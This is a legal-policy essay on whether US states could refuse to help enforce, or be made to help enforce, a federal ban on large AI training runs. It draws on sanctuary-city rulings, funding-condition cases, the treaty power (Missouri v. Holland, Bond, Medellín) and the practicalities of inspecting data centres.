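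In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security claimed that New York City had failed to honour 14,916 detainers between January 20, 2025 and September 14, 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *NYC Sanctuary Laws Survive*). That is about 25 a day. The department published this count while the federal government was suing the city. The count does not show how many of those people federal agents later arrested themselves, but it suggests how much federal enforcement relies on local jails.

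The Justice Department has sued many of these states and cities and has lost most of the cases. Its first defeat in the current round came in Illinois in July 2025. The department relied on a 1996 federal statute that forbids governments to restrict officials from sharing a person's immigration status with federal authorities. Judge Lindsay Jenkins found that the statute covers only a person's legal classification, which the Illinois laws let officials share. She added that, under the test from *Murphy*, the statute could not preempt state law anyway because it regulates governments rather than private actors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* sets out her reasoning and notes the government's appeal.

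In July 2026, Judge Eric Tostrud, whom President Trump had appointed, ruled for Minnesota in *United States of America v. State of Minnesota* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Tostrud accepted that the United States could bring most of its claims, but he dismissed them, mainly because the federal immigration laws, as the Justice Department read them, would amount to commandeering. Boston won a similar ruling in 2026, according to *Court Says Local Police Can’t Be Forced to Spend Resources* (Grawert, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, which had filed a brief supporting the city's policy.

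In the New York City case, federal lawyers argued that they only wanted the court to remove the city's rules against helping, not to compel anyone to help. Judge Ramon Reyes rejected this argument on October 15, 2026, calling it a "backdoor around the Tenth Amendment". He reasoned that without those rules, the city could not stop its employees from spending its time and money on federal work. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin, 2026) quotes the ruling at length.

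These rulings would cause trouble for Congress if it added this sentence to a training ban:

> No State may restrict its officials from telling the Secretary about suspected training runs.

Only a state could violate it, and it closely resembles the 1996 immigration statute. A court that followed Jenkins or Tostrud would strike it down.

Higher courts may still disagree with them. At an October 2026 hearing on the Illinois case, judges of the federal appeals court in Chicago pressed the government to explain how refusing to help could be unlawful interference. But they also doubted that helping federal officers take custody of people leaving state jails amounts to commandeering (Bott 2026, *7th Circ. Probes Trump's Challenge Of Ill. Sanctuary Laws*). If they ruled that such modest help is not commandeering, Congress would have a better chance of requiring state permit offices to hand over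 their files on data centres.

### Where refusal becomes obstruction

A state may control its own officers but not federal ones. The Supreme Court drew roughly this line in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), a case about people who had escaped slavery. Pennsylvania could not punish a slave catcher for something federal law allowed, but a state could forbid its own magistrates from helping him.

In 2026, federal courts ruled on two new Virginia laws. One required federal immigration officers to show identification and leave their faces uncovered. The other sets conditions on agreements under which local officers do immigration work for ICE. A federal judge blocked the first law and most of the second. On November 23, the federal appeals court for Virginia let the state enforce the second but kept the block on the first. Judge Toby Heytens wrote that "states may not issue orders directly to the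 federal government", as quoted in Police1's *Federal appeals court rules against Va. law prohibiting face coverings*.

By the same reasoning, a state could set conditions on joint inspections of data centres, or refuse to take part in them. It could not require federal AI inspectors to get a state permit, or prosecute them for trespass if they entered a data centre with a federal warrant. In *In re Neagle* (1890), California had charged a deputy federal marshal with murder for shooting a man who attacked a Supreme Court justice. The Court held that the state could not try him for an act done in the course of his federal duty.

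Refusal can extend to a state's buildings. *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (Somin, 2026) reports that in 2026 a federal judge upheld a New Jersey order that keeps immigration officers out of the non-public parts of state property unless they have a court order or another exception applies. A state university would have a weak argument if it cited that ruling to keep AI inspectors out of its machine room, because New Jersey had only declined to let federal officers use its property to enforce the law against other people. A university with a large cluster would itself be doing what the ban regulates, and would have to admit inspectors on the same terms as a private company.

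Missouri went further than refusing to help. Its Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021 declared certain kinds of federal gun law, such as registration requirements, "invalid to this state" and forbade officials to enforce them. It also let private people sue police departments whose officers knowingly enforced them, with a penalty of $50,000 for each violation. Missouri's officers then pulled people and resources out of joint work with federal agents.

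In *United States v. State of Missouri* (2024), a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit unanimously upheld an order blocking the Act. The panel agreed that Missouri may withhold its help, but held that it may not do so "by purporting to invalidate federal law". If the state wanted to stop helping, it could pass a lawful measure and "assume political accountability for that decision". The judges left the whole Act blocked because every other part served to enforce its declaration that certain federal gun laws were invalid.

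*Judge States as They Do, Not as They Say* (Justia's Verdict, 2024) criticised this reasoning as inadequate, though it allowed that the result might be correct. The criticism has some force. If Missouri may order its police not to enforce federal gun laws, it is odd for a court to invalidate that order because the legislature gave a bad reason for it. But the Act also told state courts to protect people from the listed federal laws, and a state judge who obeyed would have been treating valid federal law as void.

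For a training ban, the difference could come down to drafting. A state could safely pass this law:

> No officer of this state shall use public time or money to investigate violations of the federal training ban.

It could not pass this one:

> The federal training ban is void in this state, and no officer shall enforce it.

Both would keep the state police away from data centres. The second would also mislead developers, who could go to federal prison for relying on it.

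The Justice Department has had more success against states that give people something federal law denies them. In July 2026 it persuaded a federal judge to block Illinois laws that let some undocumented students pay the lower tuition meant for residents, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Court blocks in-state tuition for undocumented students in Illinois*. Another federal judge had upheld similar Minnesota laws in March, finding that they did not depend on residence. Offering companies computing time for banned training runs would be much closer to what Illinois did than to refusing to investigate.

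Judges also disagree about whether the United States may sue over a mere refusal to help. A party needs standing, meaning a real injury that a court can remedy. The Eighth Circuit found that Missouri's withdrawal of officers caused such an injury, even though the federal government had no right to their help. Reyes found no standing in the New York case because federal law does not require the city to assist. A suit against a state that declined to investigate AI training might therefore fail before any court considered the Tenth Amendment.

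### Paying states to help

Congress may offer states money for their help. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21, so it told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state that let younger people buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let people buy weak beer at 19, sued.

The Supreme Court upheld the condition, 7–2. Chief Justice Rehnquist assumed that Congress might lack the power to set a drinking age directly, but held that it could still use a funding condition to encourage states to do so. Under the tests he set out, the spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly so that a state knows what it is accepting. The condition should also relate to the purpose of the money, and it must not lead the state to violate another part of the Constitution.

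Even a condition that passes those tests fails if the financial pressure turns into compulsion. The pressure in *Dole* was mild, because South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. Justice O'Connor accepted most of the tests but thought that a drinking age had too little to do with building roads. The majority was satisfied that the condition made interstate travel safer, because young people were driving home after drinking in states with lower drinking ages.

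Twenty-five years later, the Court ruled that a funding condition went too far. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to nearly all poor adults under 65. A state that refused could lose all of its federal Medicaid money, including the money for patients it already covered. Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10% of an average state's budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head", and seven justices held that it was coercion.

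The Court left the expansion in place but stopped the government from taking existing Medicaid money away from states that refused it, which made the expansion voluntary. Roberts declined to say where pressure becomes compulsion, so the law is uncertain for threats to between half of 1% and 10% of a state's budget. More than a decade later, ten states had not expanded Medicaid, although the federal government pays 90% of the cost. Even a generous offer may not persuade every state, and a training ban that relied on state inspectors would have gaps wherever a state refused.

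### Conditions that Congress did not set

The Trump administration has tried to use funding conditions to end sanctuary policies. According to Somin, a law professor who supports sanctuary policies, courts have ruled that the executive branch cannot add conditions to grants without authorisation from Congress, and in some cases that the conditions were also coercive. In September 2025, for example, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the administration could not deny disaster relief to states that refused to help with immigration enforcement.

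The government has won some of these disputes. In 2020 the federal appeals court for New York upheld similar conditions that the first Trump administration had placed on police grants, because it thought Congress had given the Attorney General enough authority to impose them. Other appeals courts had ruled against the same conditions. The courts disagreed mostly about how to read the grant statute, so a clearer statute would have avoided much of the litigation.

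The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which threatens states' broadband money and other grants, is open to the same objection. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to extend internet access. A state that lost money would argue that Congress never mentioned AI laws. The administration would answer that Congress gave the Commerce Department discretion over how states use the money left after they build their networks.

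The state has the better argument, because discretion to approve spending plans is a doubtful basis for imposing a condition on an unrelated subject. A court would also ask whether the condition relates to the purpose of the money. A state law on AI in hiring, for instance, has little to do with laying cable in the countryside. The sanctuary rulings are the closest guide to how judges would treat the order, though they do not bind every court that might hear such a case.

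### A condition on research grants

Suppose that Congress itself attached a condition to a new programme of AI research grants:

> A public university that accepts a grant under this Act shall open the job records of its AI clusters to federal inspectors. If its State does not assign police to inspect private data centres, the State's public universities shall lose 5 per cent of these grants.

Congress could make opening a large cluster's records a condition of a federal grant, because it could require the same of every operator, public or private. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to losing federal money if they kept military recruiters off campus. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule, reasoning that Congress may attach a condition to funding if it could impose that condition directly.

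Congress could not order the state to do what the second sentence asks, so the second sentence depends on *Dole*. Imagine a state with a budget of $100 billion whose public universities would receive $2 billion a year from the programme. That is a deliberately large figure, and it gives these shares:

| Money at stake | Share of the state's budget |
|---|---|
| 5% of the research grants ($100 million) | 0.1% |
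| Highway funds in *Dole* | less than 0.5% |
| All of the research grants ($2 billion) | 2% |
| Medicaid funds in *NFIB* | more than 10% |

A loss of $100 million is well within what the Court accepted in *Dole*. It is unclear whether the Court would accept a threat to take all $2 billion. The state would argue that its universities could not survive the loss, even if its overall budget could absorb it. The Court has measured pressure against the whole state budget, which favours the federal government, but it has not considered a threat aimed at one institution.

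Congress would also have to connect the police work to the purpose of the grants. Grants for AI research are reasonably close to the control of dangerous AI, at least as close as highway grants are to the drinking age. If Congress threatened to withhold grants for cancer research instead, the connection would be much weaker, and the threat would look more like the one in *NFIB*, where Congress used an existing programme to force states into a new one. Adding conditions to grants already awarded raises a similar problem, because a state cannot have agreed to a condition that did not exist when it took the money.

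The second sentence also has a practical weakness, because the university would sign the grant agreement but the governor or legislature controls the police. A governor who opposed the ban might let the universities lose 5% of the money. Congress would probably get more help by paying directly for state AI inspectors, since the money would then go to the officials who decide whether to help.

### Would refusal matter for AI training?

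New York's refusal to help enforce Prohibition in 1923 hurt federal enforcement because so many people could break the law. A speakeasy needed a room and a supply of liquor. An AI training run of 10^25 operations, the Sanders and Casar threshold, needs far more. On the assumptions used for Empire AI's Beta computer, a developer would need about 1,300 of Beta's chips to finish in 90 days, which would cost about $180 million at Beta's price per chip. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need about 13,000 chips, costing $1.8 billion.

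Nuclear power is a better comparison than liquor. The United States has about 54 commercial nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each. A little over a hundred people therefore handle the daily monitoring, and specialists visit from regional offices. The federal government can find a nuclear plant and learn whether its reactor is running without help from state police.

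No complete public list shows how many American clusters could do a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. If there were 300, putting two inspectors at each would take 600 people. That is more than the nuclear commission's resident inspectors, but far fewer than the 25,000 state and local officers whose help the federal government lost in New York alone. With so few sites, the ban would also produce few enough trials for the federal courts to handle.

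The immigration cases support the same conclusion for a different reason. When a city ignores a detainer, ICE loses access to a person whom only the city has in custody. States have no comparable control over AI training. The developer knows what it is training, the chip supplier knows who bought the hardware, and the electricity company knows how much power the site uses. Congress can require all of them to report to federal officials, even when the developer is a state university.

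Refusal could still cause delays. Local police usually arrive first when someone reports a crime, and a state that told them to ignore AI training might miss an early warning from an employee. Federal agents would also have to serve warrants without local support. These problems would be inconvenient for a regulator watching a few hundred known sites, but much more serious for one looking for hidden sites.

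### If training becomes cheaper or spreads out

The case for federal inspectors working without state help depends on training staying expensive and concentrated. It is already weaker for training runs of 10^25 operations than for runs of 10^26. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the 1,300-chip cluster would draw about 2.6 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,000 homes. Plenty of factories use more, so inspectors could not identify the run from its electricity bill alone.

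Better chips would make such a run easier to hide. If computing per chip doubled every two years, about 160 chips could do the same run in the same time after six years. Better training methods would help too. Suppose that in six years a system as capable as one that now takes 10^25 operations to train needed only 10^24. Congress would have to lower the threshold to keep that system under the ban, and 16 of the newer chips could train it in 90 days. Those chips would fit in two ordinary AI servers, which many companies and university departments could afford.

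A developer could also divide one training run among several buildings connected over the internet. This is slower than training in one place, but researchers have already trained modest-sized models this way. Each building would look like an ordinary small data centre, so inspectors would have to notice that the machines were working together. If Congress bans particular capabilities, fine-tuning would also be hard to detect, because someone with a published model may need only a few chips to add a banned capability.

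If there were thousands of possible sites, federal officials would need local help much more, as they already do with small radioactive sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees power reactors itself, but about 40 states have signed agreements to take over licensing and inspecting most of the hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms that use smaller amounts of radioactive material. The states do this voluntarily and can give the work back.

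Congress could offer states similar agreements for small AI clusters, and many would probably accept, especially if the funding were generous. But a state with many such clusters could later withdraw, as New York did in 1923, and leave federal inspectors to cover them all.

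## A ban that carries out a treaty: the chemical weapons precedent

A developer could escape both federal agents and state police by training abroad. The Ban Act would therefore make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar. That policy would not be a treaty, and at first the ban would rest on Congress's power over commerce. But if a president later signed an AI treaty and two thirds of the senators voting approved it, Congress could pass a new ban to carry out the treaty. The treaty might give Congress power over states that it would otherwise lack.

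### The birds that Missouri claimed to own

In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds. Two federal trial courts held the law invalid because they thought each state owned the wild birds within its borders. The United States then signed a treaty with Great Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that flew between the two countries. To carry out the treaty, Congress passed a law in 1918 against killing, capturing or selling the birds without federal permission. Missouri sued a federal game warden, Ray Holland, to stop him from enforcing it.

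Missouri argued that Congress could not gain power over a subject reserved to the states just because the president had signed a treaty about it. Its lawyers warned that otherwise the president and the Senate could take over state elections and quarantine rules, or give a state's territory to a foreign country.

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled against Missouri, 7–2. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the Constitution expressly gives the treaty power to the federal government, so the Tenth Amendment does not reserve it to the states. If the treaty was valid, so was the law, because Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers. Nothing in the Constitution expressly prohibited the treaty, and Holmes refused to find a prohibition in "some invisible radiation" from the Tenth Amendment. He added that the national interest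 was very great and that the United States could protect it only by acting with another country. He accepted that the treaty power has limits but did not define them.

An AI treaty would fit this reasoning well, since no country alone can prevent dangerous training elsewhere. Congress would hardly need a treaty to ban commercial training. A treaty would matter more for banning a professor's unpaid research on a university cluster, if a court followed Justice Thomas's doubts in *Murphy* about Congress's power over activity that stays inside one state.

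The Court described one limit in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England, and an American military court tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain. The Court held the trial unconstitutional. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that an agreement with a foreign country cannot free Congress from the Constitution's prohibitions. He distinguished the bird treaty because it had not conflicted with any specific provision of the Constitution, and wrote that the Tenth Amendment is no barrier to a valid treaty.

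So an AI treaty could not let Congress imprison an engineer without a jury trial, but it could probably let Congress ban her training run even if regulating AI training would otherwise be left to the states.

### The chemical weapon on the doorknob

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered the child of her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical online. Over several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes usually saw the chemicals in time, but once she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

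Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. The second charge was under a 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that 190 countries had joined by the time her case was decided. Bond got six years in prison. After the Court ruled in 2011 that she could raise the states' rights, she argued that the law invaded powers reserved to the states.

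All nine justices ruled for Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the treaty power question by holding that the law did not cover what she had done. Read literally, the law covered any chemical that could harm a person or animal if someone used it for a purpose that was not peaceful, so a parent who poisoned the children's goldfish with vinegar would have violated it. Applying the clear-statement rule from *Gregory*, Roberts required a clearer sign that Congress meant to take over local assault cases from the states.

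Justice Scalia thought that the law plainly covered Bond and would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her. In his view, Congress may pass laws that help the president make treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but must rely on its other powers to carry them out. Justice Thomas would have limited the treaty power itself to matters of international intercourse. Justice Alito would have limited it to matters of legitimate international concern, which he thought included real chemical weapons but not Bond's assault.

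In *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, Dodge (2014) counts only three justices who would have recognised limits that courts could enforce on the treaty power, and two who accepted Scalia's narrow view of Congress's power to implement treaties. *Holland* therefore remains the law, though the Court seldom discusses it. In *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, Warshawsky (2024) found that the Court had cited *Holland* in only five majority opinions since 2000, while at least 1,000 law review articles had cited it.

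Scalia's view would pose little threat to an AI ban, because Congress could still rely on its commerce power. Federal prosecutors gave up the commerce power argument early in Bond's case, a mistake that lawyers defending an AI ban should avoid. Thomas's view is a greater risk. He might see a treaty about what companies build inside their own countries as domestic regulation, though the treaty's supporters could answer that a dangerous AI system can reach another country in seconds.

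The majority's way of reading statutes is a more immediate problem. Suppose a treaty banned AI systems capable of helping to design biological weapons, and Congress copied those words into a criminal law. A prosecutor might charge a graduate student whose small protein model could, with effort, contribute to such a design. After *Bond*, a court could read the law as covering only systems that an ordinary person would consider dangerous. It would have less reason to read the law that narrowly for a very large training run, which is not a local crime that states have traditionally punished. Roberts also wrote that the decision would not disrupt prosecutions for acts that could cause mass suffering.

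### How the chemical weapons law treats states

Congress made clear that the 1998 law applies to state governments. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* section bars any "person" from developing, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon. For this ban, the Code defines "person" in nearly the same words as the Atomic Energy Act, so the term covers states, their subdivisions and public institutions. A state university could not claim, as Vermont did in *Stevens*, that the word excludes it.

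The law exempts federal agencies that hold a chemical weapon until they destroy it, and anyone authorised by federal law or an appropriate federal officer to do the same. States have no general exemption, but a state laboratory could qualify with authorisation.

Congress could copy this arrangement for dangerous AI systems:

> No person, including a State or a public university, may possess a prohibited AI system, unless the Secretary has authorised that person to test it before its destruction.

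The federal government would control the exception, so Binghamton University's planned AI safety centre would need federal permission to study such a system.

The chemical weapons law also has penalties that an AI law could apply to a state university. Besides prison terms and the death penalty for individuals, it allows a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation and separately provides for injunctions and for destroying weapons.

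### Inspectors from The Hague

The Convention also created an international organisation, based in The Hague, that inspects both commercial and military chemical sites. American law makes it illegal for any "person" to wilfully refuse or obstruct an authorised inspection, and the same broad definition of "person" applies. A state-owned laboratory that handled the listed chemicals would therefore have to admit the inspectors, as a private one would. If the owner or operator of a site refuses consent, federal officials can ask a court for a warrant.

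A state's Tenth Amendment objection to similar inspections of its AI clusters would be as weak as its objection to federal inspections, because the inspectors' employer would not change what the state had to do. The state would have a stronger objection to an order that its police escort the inspectors around private data centres. Federal officials escort the chemical weapons inspectors, and an AI law could provide for the same arrangement.

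The drafters of an AI treaty could make that choice easier by copying another part of the Convention, in which each country promises to take the necessary measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Roberts read this as leaving the United States free to divide enforcement between federal and state authorities. A treaty that required local police to inspect data centres would commit the United States to something Congress might be unable to carry out.

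### The duty to notify a consulate

Whether a treaty lets Congress give orders to state officials is still unsettled. Scholars have examined the question using the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which requires the authorities who arrest a foreigner to tell him that he may contact his country's consul, the official who helps its citizens abroad. In the United States, state and local police make most arrests.

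Virginia's police did not tell Angel Breard, a citizen of Paraguay whom the state later sentenced to death, of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 1998 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, ordered the United States to take steps to stop the execution while it considered Paraguay's complaint, and the Secretary of State asked Virginia to wait. Virginia executed him anyway. Vazquez (1999), in *Breard, Printz, and the Treaty Power*, points out that the state never argued that the notification duty was unconstitutional, although it looks like the kind of order the Supreme Court had forbidden in *Printz* in 1997.

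The argument for exempting treaties from the commandeering rule starts from *Holland*. If Congress can use a treaty to regulate a subject reserved to the states, perhaps it can also use one to command their officers. Holmes required a clear prohibition in the Constitution's text, and Scalia found no text in *Printz* that settled the question. On this argument, the commandeering rule is only what Holmes called an "invisible radiation" from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment. At its limit, this argument would allow Congress to restore the gun checks by sheriffs that *Printz* struck down if a treaty called for them, or possibly if an agreement that the Senate had never approved did.

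That result is a good reason to doubt the argument. Bradley's *The Treaty Power and American Federalism* (1998) questions the argument's assumption that foreign affairs deserve looser constitutional limits than domestic ones. The line between the two has become hard to draw, since modern treaties cover many things that governments do to their own citizens. *Holland* also gives no direct support for commandeering. Holmes noted that "officers of the United States" would carry out the bird treaty, and Missouri's game wardens did not have to do anything.

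Carter (2001), in *Commandeering Under the Treaty Power*, defends exempting laws that carry out treaties from the ban on commandeering, on practical grounds. In *Printz*, the Court knew that Congress could still pay states or threaten to displace their laws. Carter argues that these methods are mostly unavailable, or less likely to work, when Congress is carrying out a treaty, so an absolute ban would burden the federal government too heavily.

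Vazquez thinks Congress can do a great deal without an exemption. He reads the consular duty as a choice, since a state that arrests no foreigners owes no notifications. If Congress could forbid those arrests, it could also allow them on the condition that states give notice. The Court accepted this kind of choice in the radioactive waste case. He shows how Congress could have rewritten the Brady Act in the same way, by banning each handgun sale until a local officer had checked the buyer and punishing only dealers who sold without a check.

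Congress could write an AI law on the same pattern:

> No company may operate 1,000 or more AI chips at one site unless state inspectors have certified in the past year that the site hosts no prohibited training.

State officials could ignore this sentence without breaking the law, but the data centres in their state would have to close. Many governors would probably send inspectors to avoid losing the jobs and tax revenue. If a governor refused, the ban would still serve its purpose, because nobody could train AI in the closed data centres.

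The sentence makes *Printz* look easy to evade, as Vazquez admits. A court might resist it because, unlike the surface mining law in *Hodel*, it offers no federal alternative. Congress would be safer if it let companies use federal inspectors instead.

Carter has the better argument about consulates. Nobody would believe a threat to stop Texas from arresting foreigners suspected of murder, so the choice Vazquez describes is rather artificial. But Congress could credibly threaten to close data centres, especially if it had already banned their largest training runs. An AI treaty therefore gives little reason to abandon the commandeering rule.

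Vazquez also warns against applying that rule too broadly, because treaties usually regulate what governments do, and a rule against federal laws that bind only governments would invalidate many treaties the Court has upheld. A ban that mentions only states would be doubtful under the commerce power alone. But if the United States and other countries promised not to train superintelligence in their public laboratories, Congress could say that it was keeping that promise, and a court might accept a law limited to federal and state bodies. Covering companies too would still be safer.

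States might also help voluntarily. One proposal would combine a treaty with an interstate compact, a formal agreement among states. New York and California could agree to inspect AI clusters on common terms, including how much notice a state must give before withdrawing.

### What Medellín left open

The Supreme Court considered the consular duty again in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling, but Texas's highest criminal court refused.

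The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3. Roberts wrote that some treaties are self-executing, meaning that courts can apply them as domestic law without an act of Congress. The treaty provisions that bound the United States to obey the international court were not self-executing. They created an obligation between countries, and only Congress, not the president alone, could turn it into a law binding Texas. Congress did not act in time, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

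The Court did not decide whether Congress could have ordered state police to give the notice. Bush's instructions concerned state courts, which *Printz* treats differently from executive officers. The majority ruled against him because he had acted without Congress, so it did not need to address the Tenth Amendment. The case therefore gives states no defence against a valid law that carries out a treaty.

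If an AI agreement was not self-executing, a president could not enforce it against a state without an act of Congress. If the United States promised other countries in such an agreement to stop all training above 10^25 operations, the University of California could lawfully continue a run above that limit until Congress passed a ban, even if the president ordered it to stop and the run put the United States in breach.
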